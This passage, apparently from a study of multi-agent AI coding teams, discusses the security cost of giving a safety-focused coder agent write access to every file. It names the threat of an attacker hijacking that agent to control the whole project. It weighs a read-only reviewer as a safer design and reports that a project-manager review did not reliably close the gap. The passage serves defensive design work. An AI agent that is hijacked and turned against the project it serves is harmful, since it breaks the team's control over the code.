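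The remedy that worked best for teams conflicts with least privilege. The coder in charge of safety could change any file, so an attacker who hijacked that agent would control the whole project. A reviewer that could read everything and send work back, but not change it, would be safer. Srinivasan and colleagues tried something close to this by having the project manager review each part for safety, but it did not reliably close the gap.
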